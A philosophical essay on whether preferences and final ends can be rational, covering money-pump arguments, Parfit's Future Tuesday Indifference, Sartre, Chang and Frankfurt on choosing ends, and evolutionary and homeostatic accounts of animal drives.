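The best-known argument for transitivity is that people with cyclic preferences will pay money and get nothing in return. Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 but could instead become an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He would not drop one rank for an extra $500, so he prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But he would drop two ranks for an extra $1,000, so he prefers assistant to full.

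The dean charges him $20 to exchange the full professorship for the assistant one, another $20 to exchange that for the associate one, and another $20 to get the full professorship back. He has now paid $60 to end up with the contract he started with, and after ten rounds he will have paid $600. The argument assumes that someone who prefers one thing to another will pay at least a small amount to get it, which is hard to deny.

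The obvious objection is that a professor who could foresee the dean's offers would stop trading. Suppose he knows that the dean will make exactly three offers. He can predict that he would accept the third, because he would rather pay to become a full professor than remain an associate professor. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him a full professor but $60 poorer, and he would rather remain an assistant professor. So he accepts the first offer, refuses the second and ends up with a contract he prefers to his original one.

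Gustafsson accepts this objection to the standard version and changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to confirm the full professorship at once. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer him the associate post, and if he refuses that too, the assistant post. The professor again reasons backwards. At the last offer he would take the assistant post, since he prefers it to the full one. At the second offer he would therefore take the associate post, since he prefers it to the assistant one. Refusing to pay would thus leave him an associate professor, and he would rather pay $20 to be a full professor. So this time he pays because he looks ahead, although he could have had the full professorship for nothing by turning down all three offers.

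Someone with cyclic preferences might still escape the money pump by resolving at the outset to refuse every offer, but he would then have to turn down a contract he prefers when the last offer came. Gustafsson argues that such resolutions do not rescue cyclic preferences. Gustafsson also finds money pumps against people who violate completeness or independence, but only something close to a money pump against those who violate continuity.

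Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the professor's three preferences are inconsistent. He could break the cycle by reversing any one of them. Someone who compares ten options two at a time, with no ties, makes 45 comparisons, which could come out in about 35 trillion ways. Only about 3.6 million of these, roughly one in ten million, rank the options from best to worst. Transitivity therefore excludes nearly every pattern of preference. But it doesn't favor any option, since each comes first in exactly a tenth of the remaining rankings, and the reverse of any transitive ranking is also transitive.

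### Maurice's holidays

The professor can also reply that he prefers the full professorship minus $20 to the associate post, but not if he could have had the full professorship for nothing. Paying $20 needlessly would be a different and worse outcome. If he may describe his options this finely, he can refuse the dean's first offer without contradicting himself.

Fine-grained descriptions of options are often legitimate. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recalls an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. When the choice is between the two apples, she takes the small one and leaves the big one for her host. Her choices look cyclic only if we ignore that taking the big apple is rude when it leaves the host with the small one, and that she cares about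 this.

Broome's example is Maurice, who chooses home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home. Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering. Staying at home when he could have gone to Rome doesn't have this drawback. So "home" covers two options, and he can rank the resulting four from best to worst:

home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

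All three of his choices fit this ranking, which contains no cycle.

Broome objects that anyone can do what Maurice did. If we describe each option partly by what the agent would have to turn down to take it, three choices between pairs involve six different options. Each option then appears in only one choice, so the choices cannot form a cycle. This works for any set of such choices, however chaotic, so transitivity would never rule out anything a person actually did.

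Broome sees two ways to stop people from making any preferences consistent by dividing outcomes more finely. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to allow any number of outcomes but require indifference between those that do not differ in this way. If looking like a coward is not a difference of this kind, Maurice's two ways of staying at home are either the same outcome or outcomes between which he must be indifferent, and he violates transitivity in both cases. If it is, he is consistent. Both methods require deciding which differences can rationally matter, and a Humean thinks that reason cannot decide this. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

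This also affects the money pump. To block the professor's last reply, Gustafsson adopts a principle much like Broome's. He treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He argues separately that it is irrational to care whether one could have kept something for free instead of paying for it. His defence of a purely structural axiom therefore depends on a claim about what a rational person may care about.

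James Dreier, answering on the Humean's behalf, lets Maurice decide whether his preferences are consistent. If Maurice really cares that mountaineering was the alternative when he stayed at home, they are consistent. If he had never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and doesn't care about the difference, they are irrational by his own standards. Dreier proposes to test this with a choice that Maurice could never face in practice, between mountaineering and staying-at-home-instead-of-going-to-Rome. If Maurice prefers staying at home in that choice, Dreier thinks the cycle is only apparent.

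Mamou finds a gap in this test. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves city life, so she prefers Rome to the mountains. But being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. For her, "Rome" covers two options, and a question about two ways of staying at home doesn't address the difference between them. Dreier could require people to compare every option in every possible context, but Mamou thinks this is too demanding. He says that decision theory presupposes a description containing everything relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory should explain which descriptions are correct.

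Dreier and Mamou both give the Humean a reasonable answer to Broome's main charge. People can be wrong about what they care about, and there is evidence of what they care about besides the choices in dispute, such as what embarrasses Maurice and whether he would still go climbing if nobody would ever know. A careless person can therefore be inconsistent. But on this answer, consistency cannot rule out preferences based on a difference the person sincerely cares about, however pointless that difference is. If someone really minded whether an apple came from the left or the right side of the bowl, the Humean would have to count left apples and right apples as different outcomes.

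### Pain on Tuesdays

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man who sincerely cares about a pointless difference. He wants his future experiences to be pleasant and cares equally about every part of his future, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

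Parfit calls this pattern of concern irrational because it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason, and the agony's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. His complaint is about how people choose among experiences, given what they like and dislike, and not about unusual likes and dislikes themselves. Some people love cold showers and others can't bear the squeak of chalk, and he thinks neither attitude could be irrational.

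Parfit compares the man with someone who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. This person would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven months, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Many people care less about pain the further off it is, and Parfit allows that this may be defensible. But he finds it hard to believe that a pain could matter half as much because it comes in week 53 instead of week 52.

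None of this violates the four axioms. On Monday, the man's preferences fit a utility function that gives no weight to Tuesday's pain. He would pay $20 that day to move the operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and another $20 on Tuesday morning to move it back. These payments are not a true money pump, because his preferences change between them, whereas the professor's stayed the same throughout. Ordinary impatience can cost money in a similar way, as when someone books a dentist's appointment a month ahead and then pays a fee to postpone it on the day.

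Sharon Street defends the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). He is one of her "ideally coherent eccentrics", imaginary people whose values are very odd but entirely consistent. Street thinks that an agent's reasons depend on what that agent values, and she is also known for an evolutionary argument against values independent of our attitudes. Her view seems to imply that a coherent Caligula who valued torturing people for fun would have reason to do it. She replies, roughly, that people who find this incredible may be thinking of moral reasons, which may differ from what he has most reason to do overall.

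The philosopher Richard Chappell describes Street's treatment of the Tuesday case in the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street distinguishes two versions of the man. In one, his concerns change at midnight, as in Parfit's description. His earlier self schedules agony for Tuesday, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the plan. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week, so the case may seem wrong because one person is harming another. In the other version, he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesdays. Street calls this man Indy and asks us to imagine him in detail. He would feel the pain but remain calm, perhaps like a monk walking on hot coals. Because he would not suffer in the usual way, his choice of Tuesday looks much less foolish.

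Chappell objects that Indy is the wrong example. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. Pain really is less unpleasant for him on Tuesdays, so he may simply be avoiding suffering, as most people do. Chappell removes this difference by imagining a machine that would give Indy the full experience of intense suffering on a Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe it was Wednesday. Indy must choose between this and moderate suffering on a real Wednesday. If he chooses the Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses the Tuesday, he no longer seems sensible.

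This is a good objection to Street's use of Indy's calm. Chappell relies on the judgement that choosing the machine is crazy. His objection does not show that an agent who chose it would be inconsistent, and he doesn't claim that it does.

One might try to support that judgement with the formal rule that people should treat like cases alike. Tuesdays are a human convention, so equal pains on different days of the week are alike by nature, yet the man treats them differently. In the post *Natural Arbitrariness* (2010), Chappell tests this rule with another case. Someone cares fully about her future pain under a full moon, half as much under a half moon, and not at all under a new moon. The phases of the moon are natural facts and her concern varies smoothly with them, so she doesn't break the rule, but her preferences seem just as crazy. A reader of the post adds that no two events are entirely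 alike, since they differ at least in time or place. The rule therefore needs a list of the differences that count, and Broome found that transitivity needs one too. A Humean can draw up that list only by consulting what the agent cares about, which in this case includes the phase of the moon.

A follower of Williams might hope that a man who thought clearly about his choice, vividly imagining the operating table, would start to care about Tuesdays. That is possible, but Parfit points out that if "thinking clearly" is defined as having no such preference, the Humean has conceded that the preference is irrational. If the claim is a prediction about what clear thinkers would want, it could be false. Even if it were true, a complete theory of rationality should explain what is wrong with the preference instead of relying on nobody having it.

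So the case involves no inconsistency, but people seem to be responding to more than its strangeness. Parfit quotes Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon just because he likes the idea, and calls it "an excellent whim". It is at least as strange as not caring about Tuesdays, yet few people would call it irrational. The obvious difference is that the man with the whim does himself no harm, while the man with the operation will suffer agony. Parfit would say that agony is bad on any day, and that people who condemn the choice recognise this. A Humean can explain their reaction by their own aversion to agony, which they can't set aside when they picture the man's Tuesday. In Parfit's original version, she can add that the man will share this aversion once Tuesday comes. But if she holds that only present desires give reasons, she can't say that he is wrong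 to ignore it on Monday. In the version where he knowingly chooses Chappell's machine and never regrets it, she has to say that he makes no mistake.

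## Whether a final end can be chosen

Consistency rules out very few ends, so a person who wants to know which ones to have needs some other guide. According to a well-known argument, she cannot settle the matter by deciding what to care about, because nobody can choose all of their ends this way.

### The regress

Suppose a student chooses medicine over music because she would help more people as a doctor. That reason moved her only because she already cared about helping people. If she chose to care about that too, we can ask why. Perhaps she thought it would give her a worthwhile life, in which case she already wanted a worthwhile life. Whenever she explains why she chose an end, she appeals to a standard, and choosing by a standard means having the end of meeting it. She can't have made infinitely many choices, so her explanations stop either at an end she never chose or at a choice she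 made for no reason.

If this argument is right, she could still have chosen medicine, and chosen it well, but she could not have chosen all her ends for reasons. This is no objection to the end at which her explanations stop, because an unchosen end can still be supported by reasons. A mother who never chose to love her daughter, for example, may have excellent reasons to love her.

A value-based theorist can also deny that every standard for choosing is one of the chooser's own ends. The student might recognise that people's health is worth protecting, whatever she cared about before, and her explanation of her choice would then stop at a fact about value. A follower of Williams would ask how reasoning could have led her to care about that fact if it didn't start from any of her existing motives.

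The other possible stopping place is a selection made without a reason. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser say that people *choose* when they decide for reasons, and *pick* when they are strictly indifferent between the alternatives, as a shopper may be between identical tins of soup. They suggest that picking may also underlie what people fundamentally are. If so, people would have no reason to prefer their deepest ends to the alternatives.

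But people are seldom strictly indifferent between important ends. A shopper who is indifferent between two tins of soup will prefer one of them if the shop takes a penny off it. Slightly better pay from an orchestra probably won't settle the matter for a student torn between medicine and music. She hasn't found either career better, but she doesn't regard them as equally good, because then a small improvement to one would have settled it. If she eventually goes ahead without a decisive reason, her decision resembles picking a tin in that respect, but differs from it because she wasn't indifferent.

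### Sartre's student

Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, describes a pupil who faced a decision of this kind during the Second World War. The young man's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French forces in England. His father was inclined to collaborate with the Germans. His mother lived alone with him, and he was her only consolation. He would certainly help her by staying, but if he left he might spend months in a Spanish camp on the way to England, or end up filling in forms in an office.

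Sartre argues that no general standard could decide for him. As a Christian he should love his neighbour, but both his mother and his countrymen were his neighbours. Under Kant's ethics he should treat people as ends and never merely as means, but whichever way he went he risked treating someone as a means. The young man decided to trust his feelings and stay if he loved his mother enough. Sartre replies that he could only find out how much he loved her by staying, so he couldn't use the strength of his love to justify staying. Asking a priest for advice would not help either, because when he chose between a priest of the Resistance and a collaborating priest, he would already know roughly what each would say. Sartre told him that he was free and must choose, "that is to say, invent".

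Sartre denies that such a choice is just a whim. The young man had to decide, since doing nothing would also have been a decision. Sartre compares him to a painter, whom nobody blames for not following rules set in advance. The comparison only partly supports Sartre's denial, because people do judge a finished painting, and he still has to explain what standard they would use to judge the young man's life.

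Charles Taylor raises a more serious objection in *What Is Human Agency?* (1977). The young man is in agony because his mother and his country both have a claim on him, and he didn't create either claim by choosing it. If he had, he could end the dilemma at any moment by declaring that one of them no longer counted. He could just as easily create a dilemma about whether to go out for ice cream. *Difficult Choices* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2007) makes the related point that if the aim is only to maximise some value, as in rational choice theory, a choice can be hard to calculate but not difficult in any deeper way. Difficult choices typically involve a clash of values, so the values have to matter to the chooser before she decides.

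Sartre thinks that conscious decisions usually express an earlier, more spontaneous choice of what to be, so he could answer that the young man may have made himself a devoted son years before. But the same problem arises for that earlier choice. If he made it for a reason, something already mattered to him then, and if he had no reason, it is unclear why the result should now bind him so tightly that he can't undo it.

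Taylor's objection refutes the claim that people create all their ends by choosing them. It does not show that the young man's two loyalties are reasons, since his upbringing might have made him feel bound by something that has no real claim on him. It also leaves open how he should decide between them. Sartre could still be right that nothing settles which loyalty has the stronger claim on him, even if he is wrong about where the loyalties came from.

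### Kate and her career

Schmidtz, in *Choosing Ends*, tries to show that a person can rationally choose a final end using only ordinary means-end reasoning. His example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but has no idea what to do with her life. She decides to become a surgeon, goes to medical school and pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier aim of settling on a career a *maieutic end*, after the Greek for midwifery, meaning an end that a person achieves by coming to have other ends.

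Schmidtz argues that a person's reason for choosing an end can differ from her reason for pursuing it, so surgery need not be only a means for Kate, even if she took it up in order to have a career. If she had become a surgeon for the prestige, she would have no reason to go on once she lost interest in prestige. But Kate wanted to settle on a career, and she achieved that aim when she chose surgery. Her interest in surgery doesn't depend on still having that aim. Similarly, Schmidtz cultivated a love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but he sees no reason to stop wanting to write when he retires.

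This account convincingly explains how someone can choose a final end for a reason. It doesn't yet answer the regress argument, because Kate already wanted a career. Schmidtz regards her wish for a career as part of a more general wish to find something to live for. Having something to live for strengthens the will to survive, so this general wish serves the desire for survival, which most people find themselves with.

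Schmidtz then argues that Kate's final ends and her survival support each other. Once she can live for surgery and the people she loves, she wants to survive for their sake as well as by instinct, and surviving lets her pursue those ends. He compares the original instinct to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind, whereas a building always needs its foundations.

However, the same circular reasoning could support very different ends. A devoted torturer also has something to live for, which strengthens his will to survive, and by surviving he can go on torturing people. Schmidtz does not claim to rule him out. He says he has shown how final ends can be rational "as choices, not as ends per se", and he accepts that nobody's ends are fully justified at the start. He therefore moves the end of the regress to a desire that nobody chose, though other ends may later support it.

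Schmidtz compares ends by asking how much each would give a particular person to live for. Kate loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so music will never give her the sense of competence that surgery does. A man whose end is to be high on drugs will become less able and less inclined to pursue anything else. Even a perfectly contented chess champion may have chosen badly if chess has destroyed his capacity to care about other things. If this comparison doesn't settle the matter and Kate can't delay, Schmidtz thinks she should pick something and hope to grow into it.

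### Making a vague end definite

Aristotle wrote that people do not deliberate about ends, but about what contributes to them. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Aurel Kolnai challenged this in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). In *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), David Wiggins argued that what contributes to an end, in Aristotle's sense, includes its constituents as well as the means to it. People often begin with an end too vague to act on, and have to work out what would count as achieving it. In Williams's example, someone planning an entertaining evening has to decide what would make it entertaining.

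A larger case is a man who wants to be a good father. He might take this to mean earning enough to send his children to an excellent school, or being at home every evening to put them to bed. If he decides on the evenings at home, they become part of his idea of good fatherhood. He may also examine his plan, find that it leaves out something he cares about, and revise it.

Schmidtz doubts that this is deliberation about ends. He points out that someone can deliberate about whether to run two miles without considering whether to exercise, and can wonder about a maroon tie without questioning whether to wear a suit. These examples are reasonable, but their ends are already fairly definite. Being a good father is a less definite end, and two men who start with it might, through careful thought, form such different ideas of it that their final ends differ.

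Specification therefore lets a person reason about what his final ends should be. It does not avoid the regress, because he has to start from a vague end and check each specification against it. The end he does not choose may be so general that few people would question it, such as wanting to live well. But a man who asks why he should care about being a good father at all needs some other end to reason from, or a fact about the value of fatherhood.

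### Creating a reason

A person may compare her options carefully, specify her vague ends and still find that her reasons favour neither option. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang imagines someone deciding whether to be a philosopher or a trapeze artist. She has thought about both careers from every angle and asked people she trusts, and she is practically certain that her reasons do not settle the choice. If she were choosing between chicken pot pie and roast squab for dinner, it would be fine to just pick one. With a career, it seems more sensible to keep deliberating, although it is puzzling what is left to deliberate about.

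Chang's solution is that deliberation has two stages. In the first, the woman weighs her *given* reasons, which come from facts about value or from her desires. If these do not settle the matter, she can create a new reason by an act of will. She might take the thrill of performing, or even her secret delight in wearing sequins, as a reason to join the circus, and this new reason may decide the matter.

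Chang seems to count the thrill twice, once as a given reason and again as a created one. She answers this objection with an analogy from physics. An apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force on the same object, and these are two forces because they have different sources. Similarly, she thinks one consideration can provide two reasons if one comes from the world and the other from the will.

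Chang argues in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* that committing oneself to a person is also a way of creating reasons. Before a woman commits herself to Harry, emptying his bedpan in hospital seems to be the nurses' job. Afterwards, the full bedpan seems to give her a reason to empty it herself. She has willed that his interests be reasons for her, much as someone might stipulate the meaning of a made-up word.

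If people could create reasons whenever they liked, a Mafioso could give himself a reason to murder a rival by willing it. Chang avoids this result by holding that people can create reasons only when their given reasons have run out. The Mafioso has decisive given reasons not to kill, so he cannot create a reason to kill. This reply works only if he has those given reasons regardless of what he wants. Even when given reasons have run out, it is hard to see how willing something could make it a reason, and Chang grants in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that such powers seem mysterious.

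Even if people do have this power, we can still ask why the woman willed the thrill of the trapeze to be a reason, rather than the satisfaction of solving a philosophical problem. No given reason can have required it, because her given reasons had run out. Chang accepts that such willings can be "up to us", meaning that reason permits but does not require them. She imagines that she and a double begin with the same given reasons. Chang takes the sighting of a rare steam train to be a reason and becomes a train-spotter, while her double does the same with rare stamps and becomes a collector. Each then has most reason to pursue her own hobby, but neither had most reason to become the person she became. So Chang does not escape the regress, which ends at an act of will that has no decisive ground, though the act gives the person a ground for what she does next.

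### A million dollars for an intention

Sartre and Chang both give the will a large part in settling a person's ends. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which the will can do surprisingly little. A billionaire shows a man a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He offers the man a million dollars if, at midnight, the man intends to drink the toxin the following afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether he has the intention. If he does, the money will be in his account by ten in the morning, and he need not drink the toxin to keep it.

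The man would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But he knows that by the afternoon he will either have the money or not, and that drinking the toxin won't change that. He will then have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. He can foresee this at midnight, so it seems he can't intend to drink it, even if he keeps telling himself that he will. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, or a hitman to kill him if he doesn't drink.

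Kavka explains that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act. The million dollars is a reason to *have* the intention, but not a reason to *drink* the toxin. He compares intentions with beliefs, which people can't adopt at will because evidence constrains them. David Gauthier disagrees about the case. He has argued that a rational man would adopt the plan to drink the toxin and carry it out, because he would do better than someone who could not. But Gauthier's man also has to think that drinking the toxin is rational, so he doesn't intend something he sees no reason to do.

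Suppose the billionaire offers a man the same sum if, at midnight, he cares for its own sake about the welfare of a village he has never heard of. So far the cases are alike. He will probably fail here too, because the money makes it desirable to care about the village but doesn't give him anything in the village to care about.

The man with the toxin fails because he has a strong reason not to do what he is trying to intend. The second man may have no reason against helping the villagers, but he can't produce on demand the emotions and habits of attention that caring involves. If he had a year, he might move to the village, teach in its school, make friends there and come to care about the villagers, as Schmidtz came to love writing. By the time the money arrived, he might no longer be helping them for the money. An agent that could rewrite its own goals would not need the year, but it would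 still need an existing end to decide which goals to adopt.

The toxin puzzle suggests that nobody can care about something at will merely because caring would be useful. People might still come to care about something by arranging their lives so that they will. Even if a person can make one of Chang's commitments in an instant, this doesn't show that people can care at will, because a person can be committed to someone without caring about them. Chang describes an unhappy wife who has willed that her husband's interests be reasons for her, and who remains committed to him though she despises him and has no desire to help him.

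### Caring without choosing

Harry Frankfurt thinks Sartre overlooked the difference between deciding and caring. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), he points out that Sartre's student might decide to stay with his mother rather than join the Free French, and then find that he could not go through with it. The decision would have settled what he intended to do, but not which of the two he cared about more.

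Frankfurt is especially interested in people who cannot help caring about something. He calls this *volitional necessity*, and one of his examples is Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other. In a later essay, he describes a mother who concludes after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the time comes, she finds that she can't bring herself to do it, though no external force prevents her. She also does not want to become someone who could, which distinguishes her from an addict whose craving defeats him against his will. A woman who can't stop loving a violent husband and wishes she could would be closer to the addict.

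On this view the regress ends at something unchosen, which Frankfurt does not consider a defect. In a passage that Schmidtz quotes, Frankfurt argues that a person can consider what his final ends should be only if his will is "already fixed" in some respects. If someone could change everything he cared about at any moment, he would have nothing to base a change on. Frankfurt adds that what is fixed now need not stay fixed forever. Schmidtz agrees, and notes that people slowly change their characters through their choices.

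Volitional necessity explains why some ends do not feel arbitrary to those who have them. But someone can be unable to stop caring about something that is not worth the trouble. Susan Wolf makes this objection in *The True, the Good, and the Lovable* (2002). She thinks that whether a person should care about something depends partly on whether it is worth caring about, and also on whether it suits the person and whether caring about it will do any good. In a later book, Wolf discusses a woman whose life revolves around her pet goldfish. The woman may be devoted and happy, but Wolf thinks something has gone wrong if the goldfish are the main thing she lives for.

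Frankfurt allows that people can care about the wrong things. His 1982 paper mentions a man who cares a great deal about not stepping on the cracks in the pavement. Frankfurt says the man makes a mistake, because it isn't important to him to make the cracks important to himself. Frankfurt is judging the end by what caring about it does for the person. In his reply to Wolf, he maintains that the value of loving something, for the person who loves it, comes from the loving itself and doesn't depend on the worth of what is loved. Someone who loves an evil cause may deserve moral condemnation for the harm he does, but on Frankfurt's view he may still have gained what people gain from loving something.

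Frankfurt is more persuasive about love for particular people. Parents do not love their children for being better than other children, and they would not stop if their children turned out to be worse. Wolf can accept this, because she asks only that the object be worth caring about, not that it be the best available. Her view fits causes and projects better. A woman who discovers that the charity she served for thirty years was a fraud is likely to feel that she wasted her devotion, even though it gave her a purpose.

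*The Conditions and Possibility of Commitment*, a doctoral dissertation, goes further than Wolf and argues that a person can't be committed to anything without believing in values that are independent of her. The woman's reaction suggests that people often have such a belief. But even if everyone had to have it, it could still be false. Frankfurt could also explain the woman's disappointment by saying that she cared about relieving poverty and learned that she had not done so.

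## Where the drives of animals and people come from

Schmidtz traced Kate's choice of surgery to a desire for survival. Nobody chose that desire, but it has causes. For the drives that people share with other animals, the most important cause is natural selection, which can make an animal dislike bitter fruit even though the animal knows nothing about poison.

### Spitting out the berry

Suppose that some animals in a population spit out bitter berries and others swallow them.

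1. The difference is partly inherited, so the young of spitters tend to spit.
2. Many of the poisonous berries in the area are bitter, and most of the wholesome ones are not.
3. Swallowers therefore die before breeding more often than spitters do.
4. The next generation contains a larger share of spitters, and the same thing happens again.

Even a small survival advantage is enough for a reaction to spread. Suppose that one animal in a hundred spits out bitter berries and the rest swallow them, that the young always react as their parents did, and that poison kills 5 per cent of the swallowers before they breed and none of the spitters. The ratio of spitters to swallowers is then multiplied by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, each generation. After about 180 generations, 99 animals in a hundred are spitters. They would not have spread if bitterness had nothing to do with poison, or if they had lost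 more than 5 per cent of their young by throwing away wholesome berries.

Biologists call the advantage that spreads a trait in this way *fitness*. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, warns against equating it with the number of offspring one individual happens to have. An animal that spits out bitter berries may drown in a flood before it has any young, but animals that spit them out still tend to leave more young than animals that swallow them.

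The psychologist Donald Campbell called mechanisms like the dislike of bitterness *vicarious selectors*. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, explains that such a mechanism rejects a bad action before it can kill the animal, so selection happens inside the animal instead of through poison killing members of the population. (He uses this account to argue against the orthogonality thesis.) Some selectors are very simple. A swimming bacterium changes direction whenever it senses that food is getting scarcer, and keeps doing so until it is heading towards the food.

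Campbell thought that selectors form a hierarchy in which later ones stand in for earlier ones. Pain makes an animal pull away from a thorn, which prevents a worse injury. An animal that can recognise a thorn bush and anticipate the pain can avoid touching the thorn. Each step spares the animal some harm but adds a possible error, since the bush may have no thorns. Heylighen's example of such an error is a poisonous fruit that tastes sweet.

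John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, say that organisms execute their adaptations and do not pursue fitness itself. An *adaptation* is an inherited feature that spread because it helped its bearers, or their relatives, to reproduce. An animal that spits out a berry, for example, isn't trying to leave descendants. If a woman salts her eggs, Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt and how that mechanism would have worked in the conditions in which it evolved, not how the salt will increase her fitness. They accept that some adaptations work by giving an animal goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but they doubt that any brain could have fitness itself as a goal. Their doubt is understandable, since an animal can taste a berry but can't perceive how eating it will reduce the number of its grandchildren.

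One might object that this confuses how a mechanism works with what it achieves. A chess computer only executes instructions, yet its opponent does well to assume that it is trying to win. The comparison is fair while an animal lives in the conditions in which its drives evolved, because most of its behaviour will then look like an attempt to leave descendants. In other conditions, we would predict different behaviour from an animal that was trying to leave descendants than from one that was following its drives. Someone who cared only about fitness would lose interest in saccharin on learning that it contains no energy, but people who know this still enjoy it.

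### Thirst as a distance

A bitter berry tastes much the same at any hour, whereas the attraction of water depends on how much water the body lacks. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a mathematical model of drives of this second kind. They describe the body by a list of quantities, such as temperature and blood sugar, each of which has an ideal level called its *set point*. They use "drive" for something that rises and falls from moment to moment, namely the distance between the body's present state and its set points. The reward of an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

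D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Here H is the state of the body, hᵢ is the current level of one quantity, hᵢ* is its set point, and K is the change the outcome makes. The numbers n and m determine how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from its set points.

The simplest useful case has one quantity, water, with n = 2 and m = 1, so the drive is the square of the deficit. The table gives the reward for drinking 2 units of water.

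| Deficit before drinking | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

At a deficit of 1, the drink takes the animal from one unit below the set point to one unit above it, so the drive stays the same. An animal that needs no water finds the drink unpleasant.

The same arithmetic makes the animal cautious. If its deficit is 4, a guaranteed drink of 2 units brings a reward of 12. An even chance of 4 units or nothing provides the same amount of water on average, but an average reward of only 8.

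Keramati and Gutkin themselves require n > m > 1, which means that one need can reduce the value of meeting another. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for water alone is still the square of the deficit. But if the animal is also 4 units short of food, the drink that was worth 12 is worth only about 6. This fits experiments in which hunger reduces sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

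They also prove that, if an animal gives less weight to later rewards, the behaviour that brings it the most reward also keeps its body closest to the set points, when later deviations are given less weight too. So the animal can keep its body stable by seeking rewards, without having stability as a goal.

This depends on the animal correctly estimating what food and drink will do to its body. An animal can't wait for digestion, so in the model it estimates the effect from taste and smell. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that saccharin attracts animals because its taste leads them to overestimate how much of their need it will meet. They also describe an older experiment with thirsty animals that had learned to peck a key for water. When a new key delivered water to the mouth, the animals learned to peck it. When it delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach, they did not, although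 the water would have relieved their thirst just as well. In related tests, when animals stopped seeking water depended on the total amount they had received by either route. The rewarding effect of a drink is therefore partly separate from its effect on thirst.

The model does not explain why a set point is where it is. Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points, along with n and m, as fixed by evolution. The model also suits some drives better than others. Thirst and cold are easy to describe as distances from a set point, but a parent's attachment to a child has no obvious set point.

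### Sickness, shock and salt

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, found that the cues rats learned to avoid depended on whether they had been made sick or given a shock. They gave rats saccharin-flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever a rat licked it. They then made some of the rats sick, with radiation or an injection of lithium, and gave others an electric shock to the feet. When they later tested the taste separately from the light and noise, the sick rats had a much stronger aversion to the taste, and the shocked rats to the light and noise. This contradicted the view of many psychologists in the 1960s that the laws of learning were the same for every cue and every consequence, so that a rat should learn to fear a light before an illness as easily as a taste.

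Because the results reversed, they can't be explained by tastes being easier to notice or sickness being worse than shock. But Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that the experiment had no control groups. Sickness might make rats wary of any new taste for a while, and shock might make them wary of lights and noises, even if the rats learned no association between the events. He and Van Miller showed that both effects exist but are short-lived.

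In 1981 Miller and Domjan ruled out this explanation with six groups of rats. Each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and then received a shock, lithium to make it sick, or a harmless injection of salt water. The next day, the rats that had been sick got a shock and the shocked rats were made sick, so all of them had experienced both. In tests four days later, the rats almost completely avoided the taste if it had come before sickness and the light if it had come before shock. They showed no sign of having learned the other two pairings.

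Adult rats might have learned from experience that what they eat affects their stomachs, so Domjan and another colleague tested pups one day after birth. They used a cardboard surface in place of the light because newborn rats can't see. Sickness put the pups off the taste but not the cardboard, and shock put them off the cardboard but not the taste. So the difference does not depend on long experience after birth. The evidence is good but more limited than the experiment's fame suggests, since Domjan counts fewer than a dozen studies with the full design.

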